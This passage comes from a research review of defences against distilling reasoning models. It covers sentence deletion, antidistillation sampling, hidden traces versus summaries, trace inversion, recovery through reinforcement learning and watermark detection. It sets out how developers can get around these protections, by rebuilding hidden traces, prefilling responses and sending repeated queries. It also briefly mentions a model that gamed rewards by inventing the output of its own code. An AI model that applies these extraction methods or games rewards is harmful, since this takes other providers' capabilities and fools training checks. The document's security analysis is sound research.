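Hartman and colleagues tested it on MATH with limits of 10, 20 and 50 sentences. For Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-1B, which scored about 20% after normal distillation, accuracy fell further as more text was deleted, but by smaller amounts each time. Llama-3.2-1B showed no such trend, perhaps because it scored only 7.8% to begin with. Deleting random sentences reduced the students' accuracy less than deleting sentences of doubt. The harm from deleting sentences of doubt contrasts with the small effect of removing keywords in Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment, although a sentence of doubt contains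 more than the word "wait".

### How much a quieter defence gives up

*Hiding in Plain Sight*, a later version of the same paper, replaces the list of opening words with a method called TARS, which measures attention. As a language model writes, parts of it called attention heads control which earlier text it draws on. The provider first finds the heads that concentrate on a few distant sentences, which it does only once per teacher. It then scores each sentence by how much attention those heads give it from text at least five sentences later. Planning, doubt and calculations all score highly, but TARS targets only planning and doubt because readers need the calculations.

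The limit on how detectable deletions are, mentioned earlier, comes from this version and has the form

KL(altered text ‖ normal text) ≤ k m log(1/γ)

Here k is the number of separate gaps, m is how many earlier tokens influence the next one, and γ is the lowest probability that any possible token can have. The limit does not depend on the length of each gap, so it is the same for deleting one long passage as for deleting one short sentence. But it is too loose to reassure a provider, because it rules out almost nothing. With ten gaps, a modest m of 1,000 and a γ of one in a million, it is about 138,000. This limit applies only when the choice of sentences to delete does not depend on the trace. When it does, as in TARS, the limit is higher.

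On MMLU-Pro, a language model rated the overall quality of normal traces 4.4 out of 5. Traces with ten deletions scored 3.7, and those with thirty scored 2.0. Traces from antidistillation sampling scored 1.9 at its weakest setting. By this measure, ten deletions are much less conspicuous than antidistillation sampling.

However, the deletions raised the traces' perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. It rose to 2.2 times its normal level with ten deletions and 14 times with thirty. A developer who checked perplexity could suspect a defence without reading any traces.

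Spotting the deletions may not help the developer much. Hartman and colleagues simulated a developer who asks each MATH question four times and keeps the longest correct response, hoping it has lost the least. A student trained on single responses with ten deletions scored 11.9%, and training on the longest of four gave the same score. Against antidistillation sampling, the same tactic raised the student's score from 7.9% to 11.0%. A developer can easily reject broken text in favour of a better sample, but every response from TARS lacks the same kind of sentence.

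Even after that recovery, the student trained on antidistillation sampling traces scored about a point lower than the one trained on TARS traces. Each result comes from one training run, so another run could easily reverse the order. The difference in the teacher's accuracy is clearer, since deletion left the accuracy of its traces at 56% while antidistillation sampling cut it to 36%.

TARS, the subtler method, also failed more often. On MMLU-Pro, it did not lower the accuracy of any of the three students. Many of those questions depend on knowing a fact, which a student can still learn from a trace with the planning and doubt removed.

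## Experiments that compare summaries with full reasoning traces

A user still receives most of a reasoning trace after ten deletions, but commercial providers usually withhold the whole trace and show a summary instead. Anthropic and OpenAI have both trained student models on full traces and on summaries to see how much difference withholding the trace makes.

### How a provider makes a summary

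A second model usually reads the hidden trace and writes the summary. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), this model is typically cheaper and less capable than the teacher. On competitive programming problems, Claude models' hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary.

Suppose a model has to repair a program that sometimes prints the wrong date. Its full reasoning trace records that it suspected the time zone, ran a test that ruled this out, noticed that only the last day of each month failed, and changed one line. A summary might read, "I traced the fault to the handling of month ends and corrected it." This gives the diagnosis and the result but leaves out the wrong guess, the test, and the observation that led to the right line.

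Getting a summary instead of the full reasoning trace makes little difference to a user who only wants a working program. But the summary doesn't show a student model how to search for an unknown fault, which it will have to do on new problems. Because the summary is shorter, fine-tuning on it also makes fewer small corrections to the student.

Training on summaries may also teach a student model to reason too briefly, so that it uses less computation on hard problems. This is another reason to expect summaries to harm the student's performance most on problems that need long reasoning.

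We can't infer from the earlier experiments with damaged traces how much summaries harm distillation. When Li, Cao and colleagues deleted steps, they left gaps in the argument. A summary omits even more text but connects what remains into a coherent account.

### Anthropic's coding test

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company tries to limit the data that distillers can collect. To support that work, Anthropic trained student models on the outputs of its model Claude Opus 4.8. The journalist 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that training on full traces produced a score of 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repair tasks, and training on summaries produced 71.8%.

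The gap of 8.6 points amounts to 43 of the 500 tasks. Chance in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain it, because two equally good models would differ by more than about five points only around one time in twenty. Scores can also vary between training runs of the same student, and the article gives only one score for each kind of text, so readers can't tell how much this variation contributed to the gap.

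许 does not identify the student, the amount of training data or the undistilled baseline. The share of the gain that summaries removed depends heavily on that baseline:

| Assumed undistilled baseline (%) | Share of gain removed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 63.2 | 50% |
| 70 | 83% |

The student's baseline score can't be below zero, so summaries removed at least 11% of the gain. They removed more than half of it only if the baseline was above 63.2%. A student with extensive training in programming might well score that high, while one trained only on general text would probably start much lower.

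SWE-bench Verified also has known faults. The news digest Rosa Del Mar (2026) notes that some tests accept only a specific function name or string, which a model may have to guess. The research group Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that in February 2026 OpenAI declared the benchmark no longer useful. OpenAI had found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, and that models had seen some of the problems in training.

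Bad tests lower both students' scores, so they do not explain the gap by themselves. Prior exposure is harder to rule out. If the training tasks resembled the benchmark and Claude remembered some of the original repairs, its full traces could include details of those repairs that the summaries left out. The student trained on full traces would then improve more on the benchmark than at programming in general.

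### OpenAI's security tests

OpenAI published a similar comparison in November 2026, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), reports that a teacher of the same class as OpenAI's Astra models carried out programming and defensive security work, and that OpenAI then trained two copies of one starting model on records of that work, one with the summaries a user would see and the other with the full traces. The training consisted of fine-tuning followed by light reinforcement learning (O’Shei, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, 2026).

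Both students then took two tests of cybersecurity skill. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as programs used in web browsers. The table shows percentage scores at the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens. The last column gives the smallest share of the gain that summaries could have removed, calculated by assuming a baseline of zero.

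| Test and stage of training | Summaries | Full traces | Smallest possible share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 | 32% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2 | 36.0 | 27% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 | 89% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6 | 38.4 | 20% |

OpenAI's design is stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because OpenAI makes clear that both students began as the same model. It also tests whether skills carry over from one kind of work to another. The teacher's tasks were defensive, but the student trained on full traces became better at attacking software than the student trained on summaries. OpenAI concludes that large numbers of full traces can teach skills beyond the original work, even when that work was permitted, and that protecting the traces limits this.

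Reinforcement learning did not reliably narrow the gap between the summary student and the full-trace student. On SEC-bench Pro the difference shrank from 11.8 points to 7.8, but on ExploitBench it grew from 6.4 to 9.8. On both tests, however, the summary student after reinforcement learning scored higher than the full-trace student before it. A developer who has only summaries but can run some reinforcement learning may therefore get a better model than one who has full traces and stops at fine-tuning.

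The rise from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro also casts doubt on the 89% in the table, because light reinforcement learning rarely builds a difficult skill from nothing. The student trained on summaries probably already had much of the necessary knowledge and lacked something easier to acquire, such as the habit of working until a task is finished. If so, its score right after fine-tuning made the summaries look more protective than they were.

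The article gives no score for the starting model. It also lacks the right baseline for the results after reinforcement learning, which would be a third copy of the model that received the same reinforcement learning but no distillation. Without these baselines, readers can't tell how much of the summary student's 26.2% or 30.6% came from the teacher.

Both companies already hide their traces, so they have an interest in results that support hiding them. However, OpenAI published one result that counts against hiding them, and it plans further tests with other student models and training procedures.

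### Why summaries won at a small budget

The unfavourable result came from ExploitBench, where OpenAI also tested the students with a smaller reasoning budget after reinforcement learning. With about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% and the student trained on full traces scored 13.6%.

When the token budget rose from 16,000 to 520,000, the student trained on summaries gained 8.2 points and the student trained on full traces gained 22.4. Full traces seem to have taught the student to make use of long reasoning, which helps little when the budget is small.

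A likely reason is that the full-trace student learned to work at length and often ran out of tokens before completing an attack. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that distilled students can reproduce their teachers' long, unnecessary reasoning. Counting how many attempts hit the token limit would test this explanation, but 日本時事新聞 does not report that number.

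An independent experiment in *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) found a similar trade-off. Students trained on compressed traces were less accurate than those trained on full traces, but they wrote shorter responses and their efficiency per token was up to 18 times higher. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) found that longer reasoning chains from the teacher made students notably worse. That study centred on MMLU-Pro, whose many factual questions may benefit less from long reasoning.

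The reversal means that the value to a provider of hiding traces depends on what its rival wants to build. A company that plans to sell a cheap, fast assistant would run it on a small budget, where summaries may be the better training material. An attacker looking for a way into a browser can let a model work for hours, so results at the largest budget are more relevant to OpenAI's security concern.

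Even then, an attacker could split the 520,000 tokens into about 32 attempts of 16,000 tokens each. Attackers can usually check whether an exploit works, so one success would be enough. Many short attempts by the summary student might therefore recover some of the 9.8-point gap, although repeated attempts help less if they all fail for the same reason. The published scores do not cover this strategy.

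### How much the summary itself teaches

Students trained on summaries had final scores fairly close to those of students trained on full traces. They reached 89% of the full-trace score on SWE-bench Verified and, after reinforcement learning, 73% on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro at the largest budget. These percentages overstate what the students learned from the summaries, because they also include what the students could do before distillation and what they learned from the rest of the teacher's output.

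Griot and colleagues ran a larger test of how much a short text can preserve. Two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and gpt-oss-120B, each wrote about 283,000 correct traces. Two other models compressed these to between 8.6% and 21.0% of their original length, making them about as short as commercial summaries or shorter. Students of every size were most accurate when trained on full traces, whichever teacher wrote them. Students trained on the compressed versions retained up to 96% of that accuracy.

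That figure is a best case, and it measures the student's score rather than its gain, so compression may have removed much more than 4% of the gain. The compression also had a different purpose from a provider's summary. Griot and colleagues wanted efficient training data, while a provider can tell its summariser to leave out whatever would help a student model most.

Griot and colleagues compared compressed reasoning traces with full traces cut to the same length. Students trained on the compressed traces usually performed as well as or better than those trained on the truncated ones, especially when the students were smaller models. A summary that covers the whole solution is therefore likely to be more useful to a developer than an equally long fragment of the trace.

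The clearest evidence about fragments comes from *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a study of web agents, which are models that operate websites. It compares students trained on the same teacher's actions but with different amounts of reasoning attached. The teacher's reasoning blocks averaged 1,011 characters. The scores are success rates on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks.

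| Reasoning in the training data | Student's success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full | 41.5 |
| None | 33.6 |
| Cut to 500 characters per block | 31.0 |
| Cut to 250 characters per block | 26.8 |

Cutting the reasoning short did more harm than removing it, probably because the student learned to stop mid-thought. A proper summary should avoid that problem because it has an ending. However, another result in the same study hints that summarised reasoning can also be worse than none. When the teacher had a larger thinking budget, its visible reasoning did not get longer, and the student's success rate was only 24.4%. The study's hypothesis is that the teacher did more hidden thinking and wrote down only a condensed version. This evidence is weak because the larger budget may also have changed the teacher's actions.

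The student trained only on the teacher's actions, without any reasoning, reached 81% of the full-trace student's score. This is the more important comparison for Anthropic and OpenAI. Programming and security work also leave a detailed record outside the reasoning, such as the files a model opened, the commands it ran and the code it wrote. A student can learn a good deal of method from that record, and customers need most of the record.

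The students trained with summaries at both companies may therefore have learned more from the teacher's visible work than from the summaries. Training a student on the visible work alone would settle this, but neither news article mentions such a test. If that student scored about as well as the one trained with summaries, the summaries would be adding almost nothing, and a provider could keep showing them to users at little risk. If it scored much lower, the summaries would be teaching a substantial part of the skill. They would also be more useful to a developer who rebuilds longer traces from them, using a method such as Trace Inversion, which *TraceForge* (2026) describes.

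The best-supported estimate so far is that training a student on summaries instead of full traces lowers its scores on demanding programming and security tests by roughly 8 to 10 points when it has plenty of room to reason. That would be a useful delay for a provider with a small lead over its rivals, but a rival would still have a student that can do most of what one trained on full traces can.

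## Experiments in which the student gets further training or rebuilt traces

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained the student once on the teacher's text and then tested it. A real developer can also clean the text, ask the same question again, reconstruct missing reasoning or continue with reinforcement learning. The same defence can look strong or useless depending on which of these steps an experiment includes.

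### What counts as breaking a defence

For Libon and colleagues, the claim that a defence works has no clear meaning until it specifies the developer it should stop. They describe a developer by three things:

- The query budget is the total number of requests the developer can send to the teacher.
- The data budget is the number of different questions the developer has to ask.
- The interface profile is how the developer can interact with the service. It covers which parts of a request the developer controls, how the provider processes a response, and whether anything besides text comes back, such as token probabilities.

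Earlier studies usually set the two budgets equal, so the developer asks each question once. But producing a good question takes much more work than getting a second answer to an old one.

Computing power is not on the list because Libon and colleagues treat everything the developer does on its own machines as free. The provider cannot limit the developer's computing, so this is a sensible worst case. But it counts weeks of reinforcement learning as no more expensive than running a program that deletes repeated lines.

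The list also omits the developer's goal, which determines which comparison matters. A developer who wants a student as good as one trained on normal text has to recover everything the defence removed, but a developer who only wants a better model than the current one just has to beat the undistilled baseline, which is possible even if the defence removes half of the gain from distillation.

Libon and colleagues repeated the original GSM8K test of antidistillation sampling, with the same models and questions, to show how much such assumptions matter. The table shows their results at five strengths that left the teacher's accuracy at 70% or more. Each row adds a step to the rows above it.

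| What the developer does | Effect on the student |
|---|---|
| Trains on one unedited answer per question | Falls below its undistilled baseline at the higher strengths |
| Deletes repetitions before training | Beats its baseline at every strength |
| Sends at least twice as many requests as there are questions | Nearly matches a student of the normal teacher at the three lowest strengths |
| Supplies the first word of every response | Gains about 5 more points and, with enough requests, nearly matches a student of the normal teacher at every strength |

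Supplying the first word helps because a sensible opening makes the teacher more certain about what follows, which leaves antidistillation sampling fewer tokens to change. DeepSeek's service lets customers do this, but Anthropic removed the option from Claude, starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The same defence would therefore protect Anthropic better than DeepSeek.

Extra requests stop helping at much higher strengths, where the teacher rarely writes a clean solution on any attempt. The developer in these tests also asked again only after a wrong answer, and identifying wrong answers requires an answer key. GSM8K has one, but a developer who collects solutions to new problems may not have one.

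Libon and colleagues propose that a fair limit on requests is the number per question that an ordinary user would need to get a correct answer. Under this limit, the student recovered almost completely at the higher defence strengths, because the developer is allowed more attempts when the defence spoils more answers. The proposal relies on users noticing wrong answers and trying again, which many would not do.

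### What distillation adds to reinforcement learning

These students were only fine-tuned. Javaheri and colleagues also trained theirs with reinforcement learning, and first measured what each kind of training contributes. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on GSM8K and two sets of competition problems, MATH500 and Minerva Math. The teachers were Qwen models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

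| Student | No training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both | Added by distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 | 6.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 6.8 |

The last column is the difference between using both distillation and reinforcement learning and using reinforcement learning alone. If a developer plans to use reinforcement learning anyway, a defence can remove at most this difference, because the developer can discard the teacher's text. The difference is about one point for the Qwen students. For such a developer, b in the formula for the share removed should be the student's score after reinforcement learning alone.

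Javaheri and colleagues explain why the combination works best by contrasting imitation with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text minimises KL(teacher ‖ student), which becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher writes. The student therefore spreads its probability over all the kinds of solution the teacher uses, and gives some to wrong answers that fall between them.

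Reinforcement learning works in the other direction. They prove that a common form of it, which also rewards variety, minimises KL(student ‖ ideal), where the ideal model strongly and equally favours all correct answers. This divergence is large when the student writes wrong answers, but ignoring some of the correct ones adds little to it. The student becomes more reliable at solutions it can already find, and may never discover the others.

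Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 more than distillation did, but distillation raised pass@k more when k was large, which means it widened the range of problems the student could sometimes solve.

Suppose a student solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. In reinforcement learning, a group of 16 attempts then has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success to reinforce. If distillation raises the student's success rate to 5%, that chance becomes 56%. Reinforcement learning can then improve the student, even though it still fails most attempts.

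Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a bad habit, as it did in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This model often answers by writing computer code and then making up the code's output, which is right often enough to earn rewards. It reached 79.3% with reinforcement learning and 84.7% with distillation from a teacher that did not write code.

### Antidistillation sampling after reinforcement learning

If a student trained on altered text is less accurate but still occasionally finds correct solutions, reinforcement learning should repair the damage. Javaheri and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the student and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. They used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. They then repeated the test at the two lower strengths with a Llama-3.2-3B student and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher.

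The table shows the students' average accuracy in per cent before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

| Text used for distillation | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Llama, before RL | Llama, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Normal | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Altered, teacher loses 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Altered, teacher loses 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
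| Altered, teacher loses 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

Before reinforcement learning, the defence removed 23% of the Qwen student's gain at the lowest strength and 53% at the middle one. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on these altered texts did as well as the student trained on the normal teacher's texts. Only the highest strength did lasting harm to the student, and it left the teacher almost useless. Javaheri and colleagues think a provider would probably reject even a 10% loss.

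But after reinforcement learning, the normal teacher's text gave the Qwen student almost no benefit to protect. The student scored 40.6% with that text and 40.3% without a teacher. Runs can differ by more than this 0.3-point gain. In the earlier comparison, which used nearly the same set-up, the student of the normal teacher finished at 41.6%.

Minerva Math gives slightly better evidence. Normal text raised the final score from 36.9% to 39.4%, and the two milder versions of altered text raised it to 39.3% and 39.2%, so the defence seems to have left the teacher's small contribution intact.

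The Llama student showed the opposite result. After reinforcement learning, the student first trained on the normal teacher's text scored 3.6 points higher than the student that had no teacher, while students trained on altered text scored lower than the one with no teacher. At the defence's lowest strength, the harm grew from 1.4 points to 5.6 during reinforcement learning, so a test straight after distillation would have understated the defence's effect.

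The comparison with no teacher is a little uncertain here, because Javaheri and colleagues also report a score of 24.3% for reinforcement learning on an easier set of questions. This does not affect the comparison between normal and altered text. Javaheri and colleagues accept that antidistillation sampling can sometimes be effective, but suggest that the Llama student may simply have had a worse teacher. If so, the provider would have gained the protection by making its own model less accurate.

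The Llama result deserves more weight than the Qwen result, because providers worry about students that have something to learn from the teacher. The result shows that reinforcement learning does not always undo the harm, but one such student is too little evidence to say that the defence usually survives it.

### Traces rebuilt from summaries

Javaheri and colleagues also trained students on approximate traces that a weak model had rebuilt from summaries. Their main test used open models so that they could compare the results with those from full traces. The teacher was Qwen2.5-14B after reinforcement learning, the student was Llama-3.2-3B, and another version of Llama-3.2-3B rebuilt the traces. The column for harder tests averages scores on MATH500 and Minerva Math.

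| Traces used for distillation | Harder tests, before RL | Harder tests, after RL | GSM8K, before RL | GSM8K, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 40.7 |
| Full | 13.1 | 21.5 | 33.4 | 48.7 |
| Rebuilt | 10.4 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 36.7 |

On the harder tests, reinforcement learning closed the gap between students trained on rebuilt traces and those trained on full traces. The benefit came from the summaries, because solutions the weak model wrote without them gave the student no lasting advantage on hard problems.

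On GSM8K, the student trained on rebuilt traces finished 12 points behind and did worse than with no distillation. Javaheri and colleagues focus on the harder tests because a rival would mainly want a strong model's help with difficult problems. That is reasonable, but averaged across all three tests, hiding the traces still removed 61% of the gain that full traces added to reinforcement learning.

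A second round of distillation and reinforcement learning, on harder questions, closed the gap between the two students on the easier GSM8K problems. The student trained on rebuilt traces scored 49.0%, and the one trained on full traces scored 48.4%. On the harder tests, the student trained on full traces moved about two points ahead.

Javaheri and colleagues then took summaries from the commercial models Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They also obtained the hidden traces of the Claude and GPT models through a weakness that they reported to the companies. After reinforcement learning, rebuilt traces again gave about the same results as full ones. Google had already fixed the weakness, so they could not make this comparison for Gemini.

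The tests may have been too easy to show much of what these teachers can do. Students trained on full traces averaged 28.8% with GPT-5 mini as the teacher and 29.1% with Claude, slightly below the 30.5% with the much smaller open teacher. The hidden traces were also short, with a median of 175 tokens for Claude.

One of the questions was how many different orders there are for eating three apples, two oranges and two bananas, one piece of fruit a day. Both GPT-5 mini's visible answer and its summary contained the formula, the calculation and the result, 210, so hiding the trace could not have kept much from a student.

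Javaheri and colleagues say the main limits of their work are that the students had at most 3 billion parameters and that the experiments covered only mathematics. They expect similar results for long programming tasks but did not test them. The finding about summaries also comes from only one student model. Qwen2.5 students reached the same final scores whether they had trained on full traces, rebuilt traces or none, and the Gemma and Falcon models the researchers tried were too weak.

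### Trace inversion

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, report larger effects without reinforcement learning. Their method, trace inversion, uses a specially trained model to write a long trace that fits the question, the teacher's visible answer and any summary. They applied it to 10,000 responses from GPT-5 mini, which cost about $70, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the results.

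The student scored 77.6% on MATH500, compared with 56.8% after training on the answers and summaries alone. On JEEBench, a set of mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian entrance exam, it scored 42.3% instead of 11.7%.

These comparisons exaggerate the student's gains because training on the answers and summaries had made it much worse. Before any of this training, it scored 71.2% on MATH500 and 28.3% on JEEBench. Training on rebuilt traces raised those scores by 6.4 and 14.0 points.

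It is also doubtful that the gain came from GPT-5 mini. The model that wrote the traces learned to write them from the public traces of DeepSeek-R1, which is about as good as GPT-5 mini on these two tests. A student trained directly on R1's traces scored 79.8% and 44.8%, slightly more than with trace inversion, so a developer could have done as well without GPT-5 mini.

When the trace-writing model had learned only from a much weaker reasoning model, the student reached 73.2% and 31.6%, 2 to 3 points above its starting scores. This setup is closer to the case that worries providers, where the teacher is better than any model whose traces the developer can get.

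Zhang and colleagues also used R1 as the teacher, hiding its traces and rebuilding them with the same weak help. R1's real traces are public, so the scores show how much protection remained. The table gives the scores in per cent and the share of the full-trace gain still missing after rebuilding. LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Student and test | No training | Answers and summaries | Rebuilt traces | Full traces | Share still missing |
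|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 71.2 | 63.0 | 71.8 | 79.8 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, JEEBench | 28.3 | 24.0 | 36.3 | 44.8 | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LiveCodeBench | 28.9 | 25.6 | 30.9 | 33.2 | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 42.1 | 45.8 | 50.2 | 64.4 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JEEBench | 16.6 | 18.2 | 24.2 | 28.1 | 34% |

Zhang and colleagues write that rebuilt traces recover most of the gap. If the gap is measured from the student's performance before training, this is true only for Llama on JEEBench. On LiveCodeBench, even training on full traces left Llama worse than before.

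Removing the summaries as well gave more protection. With only answers and the same weak help, the Qwen student scored 66.4% on MATH500, below its untrained score, and 29.7% on JEEBench, barely above its untrained score on that benchmark. So the summaries supplied useful information, even though training on them directly was harmful.

### Why OpenAI's full traces kept their advantage

In OpenAI's test, the full-trace student stayed 8 to 10 points ahead at the largest reasoning budget, which seems to contradict the finding that reinforcement learning closes the gap. The two experiments differ in several ways, some of which explain more of the discrepancy than others.

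OpenAI trained its student on summaries without rebuilding the traces, which probably matters most. Javaheri and colleagues also tried this. Unexpanded summaries improved their Llama student right after distillation, but the improvement disappeared after reinforcement learning. Both groups therefore found that training directly on summaries works less well than training on full traces. OpenAI's scores do not show how a student trained on rebuilt traces would have done.

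The subject of the training data also matters. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's data came from programming and defensive security work, not mathematics. A short summary can contain the whole solution to a school mathematics problem, but not every step of a long search for a software fault, so a weak model asked to rebuild the trace would have to guess the missing steps. Trace inversion also did not improve programming scores when GPT-5 mini was the teacher. The Qwen student's score on LiveCodeBench stayed at 28.9%, and Llama's fell from 13.1% to 6.5%.

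The student's size is a weaker explanation. A student with 3 billion parameters may be unable to use everything in a full trace, which would make full and rebuilt traces look more alike than they are. Griot and colleagues report that compressing traces generally reduced accuracy most for their 8- and 20-billion-parameter students and least for a 0.8-billion-parameter student. But with gpt-oss-120B as the teacher, a 9-billion-parameter student lost less than 4 points and the smallest student lost almost 6. Griot and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, and O'Shei does not give the size of OpenAI's student.

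OpenAI used only a little reinforcement learning, and a longer run might have brought its students closer together. This is likely if the student can learn the skill by trial and error, as the Qwen models did in mathematics, because it then doesn't need the teacher. On a security problem that the student almost never solves, reinforcement learning has few successes to learn from, so the head start from full traces could last or grow. There is a little support for this in the second round of training by Javaheri and colleagues, where students trained on full traces moved ahead on the harder tests.

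A direct test would use long programming or security tasks. Researchers would train one copy of a student on full traces, one on rebuilt traces and one without traces, and give each copy the same reinforcement learning. Without that comparison, a provider should not assume that OpenAI's 8 to 10 points would remain if a developer rebuilt the traces first.

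## Statistical tests for students trained on watermarked text

A developer who rebuilds traces or adds reinforcement learning can undo much of a defence, but the student may still show signs of whose text it trained on. A provider can plant such signs deliberately with a watermark. It steers the teacher's word choices in a pattern that only the holder of a secret key can recognise, and later checks whether a suspected student's word choices tend to follow the same pattern.

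### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scheme that most later work builds on. Before the teacher generates each token, the software combines the secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The lists are the same whenever those preceding tokens recur and unrelated otherwise. The software then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token and draws the next token as usual.

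Adding δ multiplies a green token's probability by e^δ before rescaling. Suppose the teacher has written "The soup was" and gives "hot" a probability of 0.5, "tasty" 0.3 and "salty" 0.2. If only "tasty" is green and δ is 2, its probability rises to 0.76. If the teacher were almost sure of "hot", with a probability of 0.98 against 0.015 for "tasty", the probability of "tasty" would rise only to about 0.10. The watermark is therefore easiest to find in text where many words would fit. It can also damage an answer when the teacher is almost sure of the next token, because the unlikely token it boosts might be a wrong digit.

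To test a text, the provider uses the key to recreate the list for each position and counts the green tokens. If g is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, T the number of tokens tested and G the number that are green, then

z = (G − gT) / √(g(1 − g)T)

The numerator is how many green tokens the text has above the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. Unmarked text gives a z above 4 only about 3 times in 100,000.

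### Why a student needs a longer test

A student's own text contains a much weaker version of the pattern. Suppose g is 0.25 and 27% of a student's tokens are green. A sample of 10,000 tokens would then have 2,700 green tokens where chance predicts 2,500, so z would be about 4.6. A sample of 500 tokens would have 135 where chance predicts 125, so z would be only about 1.0, which unmarked text would exceed about 15% of the time.

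The expected excess of green tokens grows in proportion to the number of tokens tested, T, but chance variation grows only with the square root of T. Reaching a z-score of 4 takes about 50 tokens if half are green, 7,500 if 27% are, and 30,000 if 26% are. A paragraph can therefore be enough to identify the teacher's text, while identifying a student's may require as much text as a short book.

The trace is weak because the student has to learn each list separately. Learning which words the teacher favours after "soup was" doesn't help it learn which words the teacher favours after "train left". *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a sequence left almost no trace if it made up less than about one in 20,000 of the sequences in the training data.

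### What students inherit

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student can inherit enough of the watermark's pattern for a provider to detect it. The teacher, Llama-2-chat-7B, generated 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with and without a green-list watermark. They mixed the two kinds of text in different proportions and fine-tuned an older model, Llama-1-7B, on each mixture.

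They reported the results as p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the student had never trained on watermarked text, so a smaller value is stronger evidence. The evidence depended on what the provider could examine:

| What the provider has | Watermarked share of the training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The student's weights and the teacher text it trained on | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
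| Access by query, and the teacher text it trained on | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The student's weights only | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Access by query only | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

A provider with the student's weights can feed watermarked text through the student and look at which token it predicts at each position. This recreates the situations in which the student would have learned the watermark's pattern, so 225,000 predictions were enough. For the case where the provider can only query the student, Sander and colleagues had it write about 1.5 million tokens, which takes roughly 10,000 requests, and tested 600,000 of them.

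A provider may have logs from suspicious accounts without knowing which responses the developer used for training. Sander and colleagues tested this case with access to the student model's weights and with watermarked text making up 5% of its training data. They still obtained an average p-value of about 10⁻⁶ when only one in a thousand of the logged responses had been used in training.

The strength of the trace also depends on the kind of text tested. After training on watermarked English articles, the student showed a very strong trace in English but a weaker one in four other languages, where p-values ranged from about 10⁻⁸ to 0.01. A provider that does not know what the developer copied can run several tests and combine their p-values.

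### How the test can accuse an innocent model

The formula for z assumes that every token is independent evidence, so if a model repeats a phrase a hundred times, a chance match in that phrase counts a hundred times. A model can also copy green tokens from watermarked text that the provider put in the prompt.

Without safeguards, Sander and colleagues' query test falsely flagged students that had never trained on watermarked text, with an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. They fixed this by counting each combination of tokens once and ignoring those already in the prompt, which raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adds that the z-score is imprecise and produces more false alarms than its formula predicts. An exact binomial calculation, which Sander and colleagues used, avoids that problem.

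A provider that tests many models also needs a strict threshold. If it tested 1,000 models that were not trained on its watermarked text and flagged every one with a p-value below 0.01, it would wrongly flag about ten. With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, it would probably flag none.

### The number of preceding tokens

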